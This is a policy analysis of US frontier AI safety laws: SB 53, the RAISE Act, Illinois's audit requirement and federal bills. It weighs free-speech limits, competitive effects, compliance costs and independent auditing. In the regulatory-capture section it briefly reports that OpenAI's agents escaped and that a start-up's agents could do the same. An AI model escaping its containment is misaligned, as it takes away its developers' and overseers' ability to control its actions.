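States have the most freedom when they require plain facts about a product or service. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers who advertised "no win, no fee" services to disclose that clients might still owe court costs. A state can compel "purely factual and uncontroversial" information of this kind if the rule is reasonably related to its purpose and not unduly burdensome. Ohio's purpose was to prevent deception, but several appeals courts have since accepted other purposes.

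In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply this lenient test to a California law that required anti-abortion pregnancy centres to post a notice about state-funded abortions, because the notice concerned the state's services rather than the centres' own and its subject was controversial. The court added that it was not questioning "health and safety warnings long considered permissible".

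Two 2024 decisions by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, pose a greater threat to SB 53. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court blocked parts of a law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled content such as hate speech and disinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it blocked a requirement that online businesses assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material and plan how to reduce that risk. In both cases, the court applied strict scrutiny, which requires a state to show that its law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

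The assessments in *NetChoice* look a lot like a safety framework, since a company had to identify a risk, write down its opinion of it and explain what it would do. Sending frameworks only to officials would not solve the problem, because the court treated the *NetChoice* assessments as compelled speech even though they were confidential.

Parts of SB 53 fit *Zauderer* well because they cover facts about a company's own product, such as test results, release dates and the involvement of outside evaluators. But a framework must also explain how the company decides that a model could cause a catastrophe, and experts disagree about how likely AI catastrophes are. A developer that thinks the danger is imaginary could argue that California is forcing it to discuss that danger as though it were real.

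California could reply that the two laws in the Ninth Circuit cases concerned opinions about other people's speech, while SB 53 concerns what a product can do. The court suggested in *NetChoice* that a state might be able to make businesses measure and disclose other kinds of risk. Makers of drugs, chemicals and aircraft have long had to give regulators safety information that includes expert judgement. California could also reply that developers may choose their own words, even to say they think the risk is tiny, but this argument is weaker because X won its case despite having the same freedom.

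That reply is strongest for cyberattacks by AI agents and the theft of weights. It is weaker for biological weapons, where the danger is often information that a model gives its user, because a developer could argue that the state's real concern is speech. Even then, preventing mass deaths is about as compelling an interest as a state can have. The outcome would probably depend on whether publication is necessary, and California could cite cases such as GPT-5.3-Codex, in which outsiders noticed a possible violation by comparing public documents.

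A company would also find it hard to overturn all of SB 53 before it is enforced. Under *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a challenger asking a court to strike down an entire law on free speech grounds must show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. Many of SB 53's requirements call for the disclosure of simple facts, such as a model's release date and the languages it supports.

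The ban on misleading statements raises a separate free speech problem. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and refused to treat all false statements as unprotected. States can punish false advertising, but SB 53 covers anything a developer says about catastrophic risk, including a remark by its chief executive in a political debate. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith will protect most such remarks, and a cautious attorney general would enforce the ban mainly against claims about products.

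If a court struck down part of SB 53, a severability clause would keep the rest in force. Without the duty to publish a framework, developers would still have to report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers, but the public could no longer check whether a company was following its framework.

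## What does mandatory publication do to competition?

Supporters of publication laws hope to stop AI companies from skipping safety work to keep up with their rivals. Critics expect the laws to expose trade secrets and shield the biggest companies from challengers. Both sides often treat publication and stricter duties as the same, although publishing a document burdens a company much less than a duty such as holding back a model until outsiders have tested it.

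### The temptation to skip tests

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026) warned of a "race to the bottom" driven by commercial incentives. Companies can end up in such a race even if none of them wants one. Suppose two companies are about to release competing models. Each can test its model fully or skip some tests and release sooner. The table shows what each would earn, in units of $10 million.

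| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | A 6, B 6 | A 3, B 8 |
| A skips | A 8, B 3 | A 4, B 4 |

If B tests, A earns 8 by skipping and 6 by testing. If B skips, A earns 4 by skipping and 3 by testing. Whatever B does, A earns more by skipping, and the same is true for B. So both skip and earn 4 each, because neither gets ahead and both have more accidents to deal with. If both had tested, they would have earned 6 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

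Now suppose that skipping carries an expected penalty of 3, for example a one-in-ten chance of paying 30. A company that skips then earns 5 if its rival tests and 1 if its rival skips. Testing still earns 6 and 3 in those cases, so both companies test. Each earns 6 instead of the 4 it earned when both skipped, and neither pays the penalty. A company can therefore sincerely want a rule that restricts it, as long as the rule also restricts its rivals.

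If the penalty for skipping testing is below 1, both companies still skip it. Between 1 and 2, each does best by doing the opposite of its rival, so one tests and the other doesn't. Only a penalty above 2 makes testing the better choice whatever the rival does. California's maximum penalty for one violation, $1 million, is 0.1 in these units, so both companies here would still skip testing even if they were certain to pay it.

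Requiring companies to publish which tests they have run would change the numbers in the table only if someone reacted. Customers might move business worth 2.5 from a company that skipped tests to a rival that ran them. A company that skipped alone would then earn 5.5 instead of 8, and one that tested alone would earn 5.5 instead of 3, so both would test. Published records can also help the state catch offenders. If the penalty were 10, catching three offenders in ten instead of one would raise the expected penalty from 1 to 3.

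Rivals can also react, because companies release models repeatedly. Suppose each company tests until it sees the other skip, and then stops testing too. Skipping then earns 8 once and 4 from then on, while testing earns 6 every time. A company that cares enough about future releases will test, but only if its rival could see it skipping, and publication makes skipping easier to see. This works less well with many competitors, or if a company thinks one release could win the whole market. It is also a dangerous way to enforce safety, because a company punishes its rival by testing less itself. OpenAI's clause about relaxing its safeguards after a rival's release has the same drawback.

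Publication could even make a race more dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. In their model, the danger rose as the teams learned more about one another's capabilities. System cards describe capabilities, but companies already advertise what their released models can do, so rivals would probably learn little more from a publication law. Publishing the reports on internal use would be riskier, because they might reveal how good a company's unreleased models are, but SB 53 keeps those reports confidential.

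David Sacks, an investor who was President Trump's AI adviser, thinks companies that fear a race should simply slow down. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told both companies to stop asking for anything in return, and said that product liability, rather than an approval regime, should discipline AI. Companies do sometimes slow down alone. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic recently delayed the start of training on its next model by six weeks. But in the example, a company that tests while its rival skips testing gives up a quarter of its earnings. Liability could supply the missing penalty for ordinary accidents, but it is a weaker deterrent to the disasters that frameworks cover, because no company could pay for them.

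### Would careful companies publish anyway?

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that the law needn't force companies to reveal how good their products are. Suppose five AI companies have safety scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, which customers see only if the companies publish them. If all five stay silent, customers assume that each is average, at 60, so the two best companies publish. Customers now assume that the silent companies average 40, so the company with 60 publishes too. That lowers the average of the remaining two to 30, so the company with 40 publishes. Only the worst company is still silent, and customers can infer that it scored 20.

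The argument requires that publishing costs nothing and that customers know the company has results, can check and compare them, care about them, and draw the right conclusion when a company publishes nothing. AI safety meets these conditions poorly. Each company chooses its own tests, so the results have no common scale. A company that publishes nothing may never have run the test. Publishing has a cost, because a detailed document gives plaintiffs more to sue over. And customers may not care much about a risk that falls mainly on strangers.

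People also tend to be too trusting when others withhold information. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in a laboratory game in which one player could reveal or hide a number and another had to guess it. The hidden numbers were usually low, but the guessers consistently guessed too high.

xAI's release of Grok 4 without a model card in July 2025 shows how little silence can cost. Five days later, the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, the same maximum that it offered Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The department had presumably chosen the companies earlier, but the missing card did not stop it.

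Safety practices may attract job applicants more than customers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. Once a few have, he says, those companies become "much more interested" in the practice. He describes a similar but less regular effect among customers and the media. Amodei has an interest in this account, but it is plausible because AI researchers are scarce and can judge a safety document better than most customers can. Anthropic's reputation for caution has not stopped it from growing. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, cites a report that its annualised revenue had reached $65 billion by August, more than seven times the figure at the end of 2025. Kahn attributes the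 growth partly to Anthropic's coding tools, so it is weak evidence on whether safety attracts buyers.

Research on other industries suggests that mandatory disclosure can work when the information is simple and reaches someone who will act on it. Alan Mathios studied salad dressing before and after the United States made nutrition labels mandatory in 1994. Before then, low-fat dressings had labels, as Grossman and Milgrom would predict, but most fattier ones did not, and the unlabeled ones varied a lot in fat content. Once every bottle had a label, the fattiest dressings lost sales.

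A study of American mines is more relevant to the investors who now own shares in Anthropic. In 2010, Congress required listed companies to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports, although the government already published those records online. Hans Christensen and colleagues found that safety citations then fell by about 11% and injuries by about 13%, compared with mines whose owners did not have to report. The mines also became slightly less productive. So putting information in front of investors can help even if it was already public.

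Other results are less encouraging. Los Angeles County began making restaurants display hygiene grades in 1998, and an influential study credited the grades with a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food poisoning. Daniel Ho and colleagues showed in 2019 that the evidence did not support this. A large salmonella outbreak had hit southern California before the grades began, and admissions fell just as much afterwards in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. When New York and Pennsylvania published the death rates of heart surgeons' patients, David Dranove and colleagues found that surgeons operated on healthier patients and that sicker patients fared worse.

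AI companies can similarly improve their published results by choosing easier tests. They can also test less. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued in 2012 that a company may investigate its product's risks more thoroughly if it can keep bad findings private. Under SB 53, a large developer could test less because it must summarise the assessments it carries out under its framework, but it decides what those are. A law could solve this problem by specifying some tests that every company must run. This would also make the results comparable, but it would be a stricter duty than publication.

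### What rivals could learn

Most of a framework is of little use to a competitor. A company can't build a better model by learning how OpenAI defines "High" capability or which committee approves its releases. SB 53 doesn't require companies to disclose how they train their models or what data they use, which is the information rivals would most like to have. The basic facts in a transparency report, such as a model's languages and permitted uses, are obvious to any customer.

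A framework's existence can still reveal something to competitors. Under AGORA's text of SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model that it intends to train beyond the computing threshold. If a large company that nobody considered an AI leader published a framework, its rivals could guess what it was working on.

Safeguards are more valuable, and a company that spends a year developing a good classifier may not want to describe it well enough for others to copy. If rivals copy every safeguard, companies have less commercial reason to invent new ones. But the public gains when safeguards spread, and Amodei gives this as one of the aims of his "Race to the Top". SB 53 also lets companies redact trade secrets. And California rarely enforces agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so researchers probably carry more useful knowledge between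 companies than any framework contains.

Publication also tends to make frameworks more alike. This could raise standards a lot, since most of the companies that Stelling and colleagues scored fell far short of the best provisions already in use. Common thresholds would also make companies easier to compare. Ayobami (2025) points out in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that one company might pause a model's release while another considers a similar model safe, because their thresholds differ. For example, Meta acted only if a model had every ability an attack required, whereas OpenAI or Anthropic might act if it had only some of them.

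But companies can copy loopholes as easily as safeguards, and several now make their promises depend on what rivals do. They may also share blind spots. CSIS found that the same few companies, including Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, had advised legislators on both the American and European rules. SB 53 also requires large developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices". If the leading companies have all overlooked a danger, a newcomer that follows their example will probably overlook it too.

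Convergence would harm competition directly if companies used it to hide an agreement on prices or release dates. Publishing a framework is not such an agreement, but private talks about when to release models would be riskier. Partly for that reason, companies that want to slow down together may need the government's involvement.

### What compliance costs

Estimates of the cost of complying are rough and usually come from people with a view about regulation. *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), by The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, estimated the cost of complying with a draft of the Act that was stricter than the final version. It assumed that a company would need five extra staff for at least three months per model, an outside evaluation, and new systems for documentation and quality control.

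| Operations used in training | Investment in the model | Estimated cost of compliance | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10^26 | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

Both sides can cite these figures. The cost is small in every case, which is why The Future Society called it negligible and recommended tougher rules. But the larger model needs about 33 times the investment and less than twice the compliance spending, so the burden is proportionally much heavier for the smaller developer. The estimate also leaves out time lost waiting for results and the cost of any safeguards the results show are needed.

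Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked several chatbots to read the original RAISE Act, which was stricter than the final version, and estimate how many hours compliance would take. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. Rinehart presents this as a burden, but at $200 an hour even 2,810 hours would cost only $562,000, about 0.11% of the revenue of a company at the $500 million threshold. The chatbots had no data on actual compliance, and the wide range suggests the figures are guesses. Conventional estimates may be no better. AEI, which also published Rinehart's article, calls them "notoriously unreliable" in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US* and tries chatbots as an alternative.

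Differences between state laws add some work for companies. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes New York's law as "another unique state standard" and gives its 72-hour deadline for incident reports as an example. A company could handle this difference by meeting New York's deadline everywhere. Complying would be more expensive if states began to require different tests.

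Stricter duties are a much heavier burden than paperwork. OpenAI strengthened the security of its training and testing after the Hugging Face attack, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The company said this caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and used a meaningful amount of computing power. Kahn reports that OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks, and that some of its largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August.

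| Duty | Main cost | Likely effect on challengers |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework and reports | Staff and lawyers' time | Small, especially with an exemption |
| Undergo a yearly audit | Fees, and staff time to help the auditor | Moderate for a company just above the threshold |
| Monitor models during training | Engineers and computing power | Potentially large for a company without such systems |
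| Wait for approval | Time | Potentially severe for a company with little cash |

### The $500 million line

SB 53 largely spares small companies from having to publish a framework, since only large developers need one. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that neither California's law nor New York's is aimed at small developers. Most AI start-ups are not covered at all, because they have never trained a model with anywhere near the threshold of 10^26 operations.

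A start-up that uses only a little computing power to adapt someone else's frontier model, for example to serve accountants, probably has no duties under SB 53. The adapted model may itself be a frontier model, because the law counts the computing power used in both the original training and the fine-tuning. But a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the law's threshold.

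Very few companies are covered. Citing estimates by the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above the computing threshold in May 2026: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. It concluded that in practice only xAI and OpenAI would be covered. The true number must be higher, since developers seldom publish how much computing power they use and Anthropic has already published a compliance framework. Even so, any covered company has spent so much on chips that a few thousand hours of paperwork won't decide whether it can compete.

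Publication costs too little to discourage a company from growing past the revenue threshold, and the test uses the previous calendar year's revenue, which gives a fast-growing company time to prepare. The ownership rule matters more, since a start-up counts as large if a big company controls it, but not if the big company holds a minority stake without control. A start-up that wants to avoid the full duties therefore has a slight reason to prefer an investor to a buyer.

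The exemption reduces safety. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and customise.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture usually means that an industry has gotten its regulator to serve the industry's interests. Sacks uses the term for a company that encourages fear of AI to get rules that its challengers can't afford. He first accused Anthropic of this in October 2025. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, quotes him blaming the company for a "state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

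Sacks repeated the charge after Amodei published his November plan for federal legislation, which includes outside audits, evaluators inside companies, and government power to block training or releases. "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," he wrote, according to VandeHei and Allen. He added that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

Much of the argument has been about whether Anthropic is sincere. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark were not faking their concern. But a sincere company can still propose a rule that shuts out its competitors, as Sacks himself has said. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign group, quotes him as allowing that Anthropic's motives might be ideological but insisting that a system of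 government permission "plays into the hands of the big companies".

The best evidence for his view comes from the EU's data protection rules, which are broader than the state AI laws. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that after the rules took effect in 2018, websites used about 15% fewer outside technology suppliers, and the market for those suppliers became about 17% more concentrated. The effect faded within months as websites added suppliers again, but Google had gained share in the meantime. However, the EU's rules applied to companies of nearly every size, while the state AI laws exempt smaller developers from most duties.

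OpenAI has also made Sacks's argument. When it opposed new state rules in 2025, it told Governor Newsom that "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot", as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. A year later it asked California to require monitoring during training, just after it had started building such monitoring itself. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the expense could create a "moat" around established companies, but that the protections might be needed anyway.

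OpenAI's request fits both explanations. A company would ask for a rule it already meets if it wanted to burden its rivals, or if, like the only company that tests in the example, it had paid for a safeguard and feared that rivals without one would undercut it. The proposed rule's scope is better evidence of its effect than OpenAI's motives are. If the duty covered only large developers, it would mostly bind OpenAI's strongest competitors. If it covered every frontier developer, a start-up with little revenue would need an expensive monitoring system. The safety case for including the start-up is that its agents could escape as easily as OpenAI's did.

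According to Kahn, Amodei replied to Sacks and his allies in August that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the frontier companies and help smaller ones, through exemptions based on revenue or training costs. Lawfare notes that he has repeatedly asked legislators to exempt companies that are not at the frontier. The record on mandatory publication supports him. SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, has such an exemption, and OpenAI lobbied against the bill. If leading companies had expected it to protect them from challengers, OpenAI would have had a reason to support it.

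Amodei's November plan is harder to judge, because its parts would affect competition in different ways. Audits and resident evaluators are partly fixed costs, as Sacks says. But Amodei also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new model to develop the next one. If only the most advanced companies had to wait, their challengers would have time to catch up. An approval system could hold challengers back if regulators were slow and dealt first with the companies they knew best.

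Kahn compares AI companies with restaurants, which must follow food safety rules. Big chains can probably comply more easily, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. Regulation and competition can therefore coexist, but opening a restaurant is far cheaper than training a frontier model. There are also so few frontier developers that losing even one challenger would matter for competition.

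Sacks's argument is stronger against the European rules than against SB 53. The European rules have a lower computing threshold and no revenue exemption, so they can reach companies like Mistral that are trying to catch up. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Brundage thought that big companies could mostly manage even the draft's most intensive requirements. That is less reassuring about a company with a small fraction of Google's staff.

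### Foreign and open-weight developers

As written, the state laws can apply to Chinese companies. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a "person" who trains a frontier model, wherever the training happens. New York's law covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, so a Chinese model offered to New Yorkers could qualify. A company like Alibaba would easily exceed the revenue threshold. The computing threshold excludes more Chinese companies, and none of the three models that CSIS counted was Chinese.

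Enforcement would be difficult. A California court would first need jurisdiction over the company, which normally requires that the company deliberately did business in the state. A company with offices or paying customers there would have little basis to object, but one that only posts a model online for anyone to download might. If that company had no assets in the United States, the attorney general could also struggle to collect a fine. The EU has more leverage because it can order a company to withdraw its model from the European market.

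Such an order would not remove copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. SB 53 treats making a model available for copying as deployment, so an open-weight developer above the threshold must publish a transparency report. But the law puts no duty on websites that host the model or on people who run it. If a foreign developer ignored the law, Californians could keep using its model.

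According to CSIS, an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act covered cheaper models made by distillation if the computing power cost at least $5 million. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The legislature dropped the clause, which CSIS thinks was probably a response to the Chinese company DeepSeek. CSIS also notes that the clause would have missed equally powerful small models made by other methods.

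Stricter duties threaten open-weight developers more than publication does. These developers can describe their tests and thresholds as easily as anyone else, but they can't monitor every user or stop people from removing safeguards. A law that required them to do so would in effect ban the release of powerful open-weight models. That would leave customers more dependent on companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to models without releasing the weights. Amodei told his critics he wants rules that "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their particular risks, but it isn't clear how a rule could do both for a model that is dangerous without its safeguards.

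Sacks also argues that regulation would hold American companies back while Chinese companies carry on. According to Kahn, he predicted "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" and said that China would not adopt the same constraints. An approval system with long queues could have this effect, but a publication requirement does not create a queue, because nobody has to approve a framework or a transparency report before a company releases its model.

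China also regulates its own developers. Since 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public have generally had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Kahn notes that China's rules on labelling AI-made content are also stricter than America's. China's assessments differ from the American duties because they mostly concern political content and need not delay a model released only abroad. But they show that a country can require checks before release and still have a strong AI industry.

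Anthropic argues that the democracies' lead in AI rests mainly on having more computing power. The company has a commercial interest in that view, which supports export controls on the chips its Chinese rivals need. If Anthropic is right, a few thousand hours of compliance work will hardly affect the lead. Long delays could, but some of the delays in 2026 were unrelated to publication laws. In June, the US government temporarily barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5. Kahn cites a report that Britain then began to assess what losing access to American models would cost, which revived a debate there about relying on them.

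## Should anyone other than the company set the standard and check it?

Publishing a framework is easy for a frontier developer, but it leaves the company to decide how safe its models must be and whether they meet that standard. The European Commission can overrule that judgement. Illinois will require large developers to hire an auditor from 2028, and some members of Congress want federal officials to test models and stop dangerous releases. Each of these steps shifts a decision from the developer, which knows its models best, to people with less reason to play down the danger.

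### The case for disclosure first

A legislature that prescribes a safety test has to pick the right one, and AI safety tests don't stay useful for long. Two of OpenAI's biology tests may already be too easy for current models, and Anthropic's laboratory trial was still running when newer models superseded the ones it was testing. If a 2024 law had required tests like these, regulators might still be using them to judge models.

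*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, calls this problem an "evidence dilemma". Legislators may entrench policies that don't work if they act too early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. According to the report, SB 53 offers a way out because it produces evidence for later laws. The state trusts companies, which have much of the expertise, to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them. When the law passed, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) also presented it as a blueprint for transparency that generates evidence, in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*.

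Another advantage of letting companies choose their own tests is that one company's results can expose another's mistake. If every developer has to use the same test, a flaw in it misleads them all at once.

These are good arguments against writing test scores into a statute. They are weaker against a regulator that sets standards, because a regulator can revise a standard without new legislation.

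Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, a Hoover Institution paper, is more sceptical about regulation in general. He thinks governments can regulate domestic use of AI, but that structural constraints weaken the usual tools for regulating development at the global frontier. One such constraint is that no country can set standards for laboratories in another. For now, though, most of the leading developers are American, so American rules would reach them.

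A disclosure-first approach also works only if the government gets the evidence, and California learned of the summer's incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. Singer and colleagues accept that California needs to make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents, and needs more capacity to evaluate models. They say the law also empowers public bodies to verify companies' claims. That overstates what the law does, because SB 53 requires no audit and gives officials no right to read what a company has redacted.

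The Carnegie writers know the law unusually well, but some of them have a stake in it. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the expert group behind the approach and has since joined Anthropic. Another writer, Michael Chen, now works for the state office that receives the incident reports.

The expert group itself concluded that someone independent had to validate what companies claimed. Its *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* set out the "trust but verify" approach. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, quotes the report's warning that "Transparency alone is insufficient" in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). ARI fears that without an independent check, California will enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases.

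### Who decides what is adequate?

In the summer of 2026, ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* made a larger complaint about the standard itself, arguing that no existing law or proposal required a developer's safety practices to deal adequately with the risks. This is a fair description of the three American state laws, but it overlooks the EU's AI Act.

ARI points out that each of the three leading developers had walked back or worked around its own safety commitments in the previous two years, and that no outside standard prevented this. It concludes that developers should advise on the rules but that government must make the final decision. A government has no product to launch, so it has less reason than a developer to relax a rule just as a model is about to break it, though it won't necessarily choose better rules than Anthropic or OpenAI would.

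Defining an adequate safeguard is much harder. The US nuclear regulator uses a benchmark of no more than a one-in-10,000 chance of serious core damage per reactor per year. Engineers can estimate that chance because they have decades of data on how often pumps and valves fail. Nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes, so a similar benchmark in an AI law would be largely a guess.

A legislature could instead impose a general duty, such as reasonable care, and let officials or courts apply it case by case. Such a duty is easier to adapt to changing science but gives companies less warning of what they must do, which was Governor Hochul's objection to New York's original bill. Or the legislature could require particular procedures, which are easy to follow and check but may become outdated. The best of these options seems to be a general duty in the statute, with a regulator that fills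 in the details and revises them, though this depends heavily on the regulator having good staff.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois lets the company set the standard and has an outside auditor check whether the company meets it. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the auditor must have demonstrated competence in the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the company can't make payment depend on the audit's result.

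The auditor must also follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Accountants have detailed standards for auditing company accounts, but few exist for frontier AI, so the first auditors will have to work out much of the method themselves.

The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", explains each deviation and recommends improvements. The report also covers the company's internal controls, the auditor's methods and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. The two law firms describe the audit's scope differently. Morrison Foerster writes that it covers the act's requirements on frameworks, while Levi and colleagues write that it covers the developer's obligations under the act generally. On the narrower reading, an auditor might not have to check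 whether a company had reported its incidents on time.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The audit duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first counts as large, whichever is later, so the public may not see a report until well into 2028. A developer that skips the audit risks the same penalties as one that breaks its framework.

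An audit could settle questions that outsiders cannot. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor could have looked at OpenAI's internal tests of the model's autonomy, asked how staff had understood the rule before the release, and reported any deviation.

But the auditor checks the developer against the developer's own framework. If the framework promises only to "consider" outside testing, the developer can pass by considering it and then not doing it. Audits may therefore give developers more reason to write vague frameworks.

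Letting companies hire their own auditors is also a problem. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this in a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each plant normally chose and paid its own pollution auditor. These auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. The researchers randomly selected half of the plants, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Auditors working under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then polluted less.

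Illinois bans payment that depends on the audit's result, but the developer still picks the auditor and can switch to another the next year. An auditor who hopes to be rehired has a reason to be lenient even if the fee is fixed. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes a design closer to the Gujarat experiment. Government examiners would do most of the checking at first, then accredit and supervise private verifiers. Developers could choose among the accredited verifiers for some work, but in the final phase the government would also assign one for each area of risk.

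ARI wants government to go first because it thinks an independent private market for this work doesn't yet exist. Few audits should be needed, as only a handful of companies are likely to be above Illinois's thresholds, but it's hard to find auditors who understand frontier models and don't depend on the companies that make them. Many people with that expertise have worked for a developer, hope to, or need its cooperation for their research. An accounting firm could check procedural matters, such as whether the right committee approved a release, but it would need specialists to judge whether a test of a model's hacking skills was any good.

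Scarcity may be one reason New York and California dropped outside checks from their bills, though politics probably mattered more. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticizes New York's act for now leaving the matter almost entirely to developers. California's SB 53 also once required companies to take part in audits, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California Pushes AI Regulation as Experts Reveal Looming Dangers*. It is less clear why California dropped them, but Newsom had already vetoed one bill with compulsory audits, so the sponsors may have thought a bill without them had a better chance.

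Some auditors will start long before Illinois requires them. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House in September 2026, and in December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by 31 January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The accord could still help Illinois by giving auditors a year of practice before the law applies, but it could also let the companies set a low standard for what counts as an audit.

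### Intervention without settled rules

In June 2026, while legislators were debating whether the government should be able to block a model, the Trump administration's Commerce Department barred non-Americans from using Anthropic's Fable 5. Anthropic decided it could comply only by blocking everyone, according to The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI*. The department abruptly lifted the ban on 30 June, after Anthropic had adjusted the model's protections.

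OpenAI faced pressure too, though accounts differ on how much choice it had. ARI writes that the administration asked the company to withhold GPT-5.6 for a time. The Economist says the government appeared to compel OpenAI to limit access to a model called Sol. The move at least allayed fears that officials were pursuing a grudge against Anthropic.

The Economist complained that the government seemed to "make up rules on the fly", and the Fable order supports that complaint. The order restricted access by nationality, which controls who gets a technology but not how safe it is. This suited the order's aim so badly that The Economist suspects officials knew it amounted to a complete ban and used it because they had nothing better. Without a published standard, a rival preparing its own release could not tell how much protection would have been enough.

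Discretion can help officials deal with risks that rules did not anticipate. Few rulebooks written a year earlier would have anticipated how well Anthropic's Mythos models could hack, and officials could respond within days because they did not need to show that Anthropic had broken a rule. But discretion would also let an administration punish a company it disliked or spare one it favoured, and a court would have few standards for judging the decision.

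The administration's other main tool is a written but voluntary scheme for assessing risks under Executive Order 14409. The Federation of American Scientists points out that companies face no legally enforceable punishment for departing from it. The measures with real force, by contrast, were not based on a written standard.

The Economist thinks America has already started licensing model releases and is unlikely to stop. If it is right, that weakens one argument against stricter legislation. Critics of licensing usually compare it with a market in which companies release models when they like, but the better comparison would be between licensing with published criteria and licensing without them.

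### The federal bills

The current bills grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. On 23 July, they introduced its sections on frontier AI as the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) gives the bill's number as H.R. 9925 and lists five original cosponsors. The bill would require large developers to publish frameworks, undergo independent audits and report incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

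In early December, Trahan released a revised version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not formally joined it, although he and Trahan are still talking. Two stricter proposals came out the same week. Senator Adam Schiff announced his MONITOR Act on 3 December (Targeted News Service), and Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act.

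All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run a system of evaluations and would let the government block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the safety standard | No binding federal standard | The federal government, through approvals | The federal government |
| Who tests or checks | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
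| Power over releases | Government can block a dangerous model | No release without approval | Commerce Secretary can block an unacceptably dangerous model |
| Stronger state laws | Remain | Remain | Remain |
| Republican backing | None on the revised bill | None | One sponsor |

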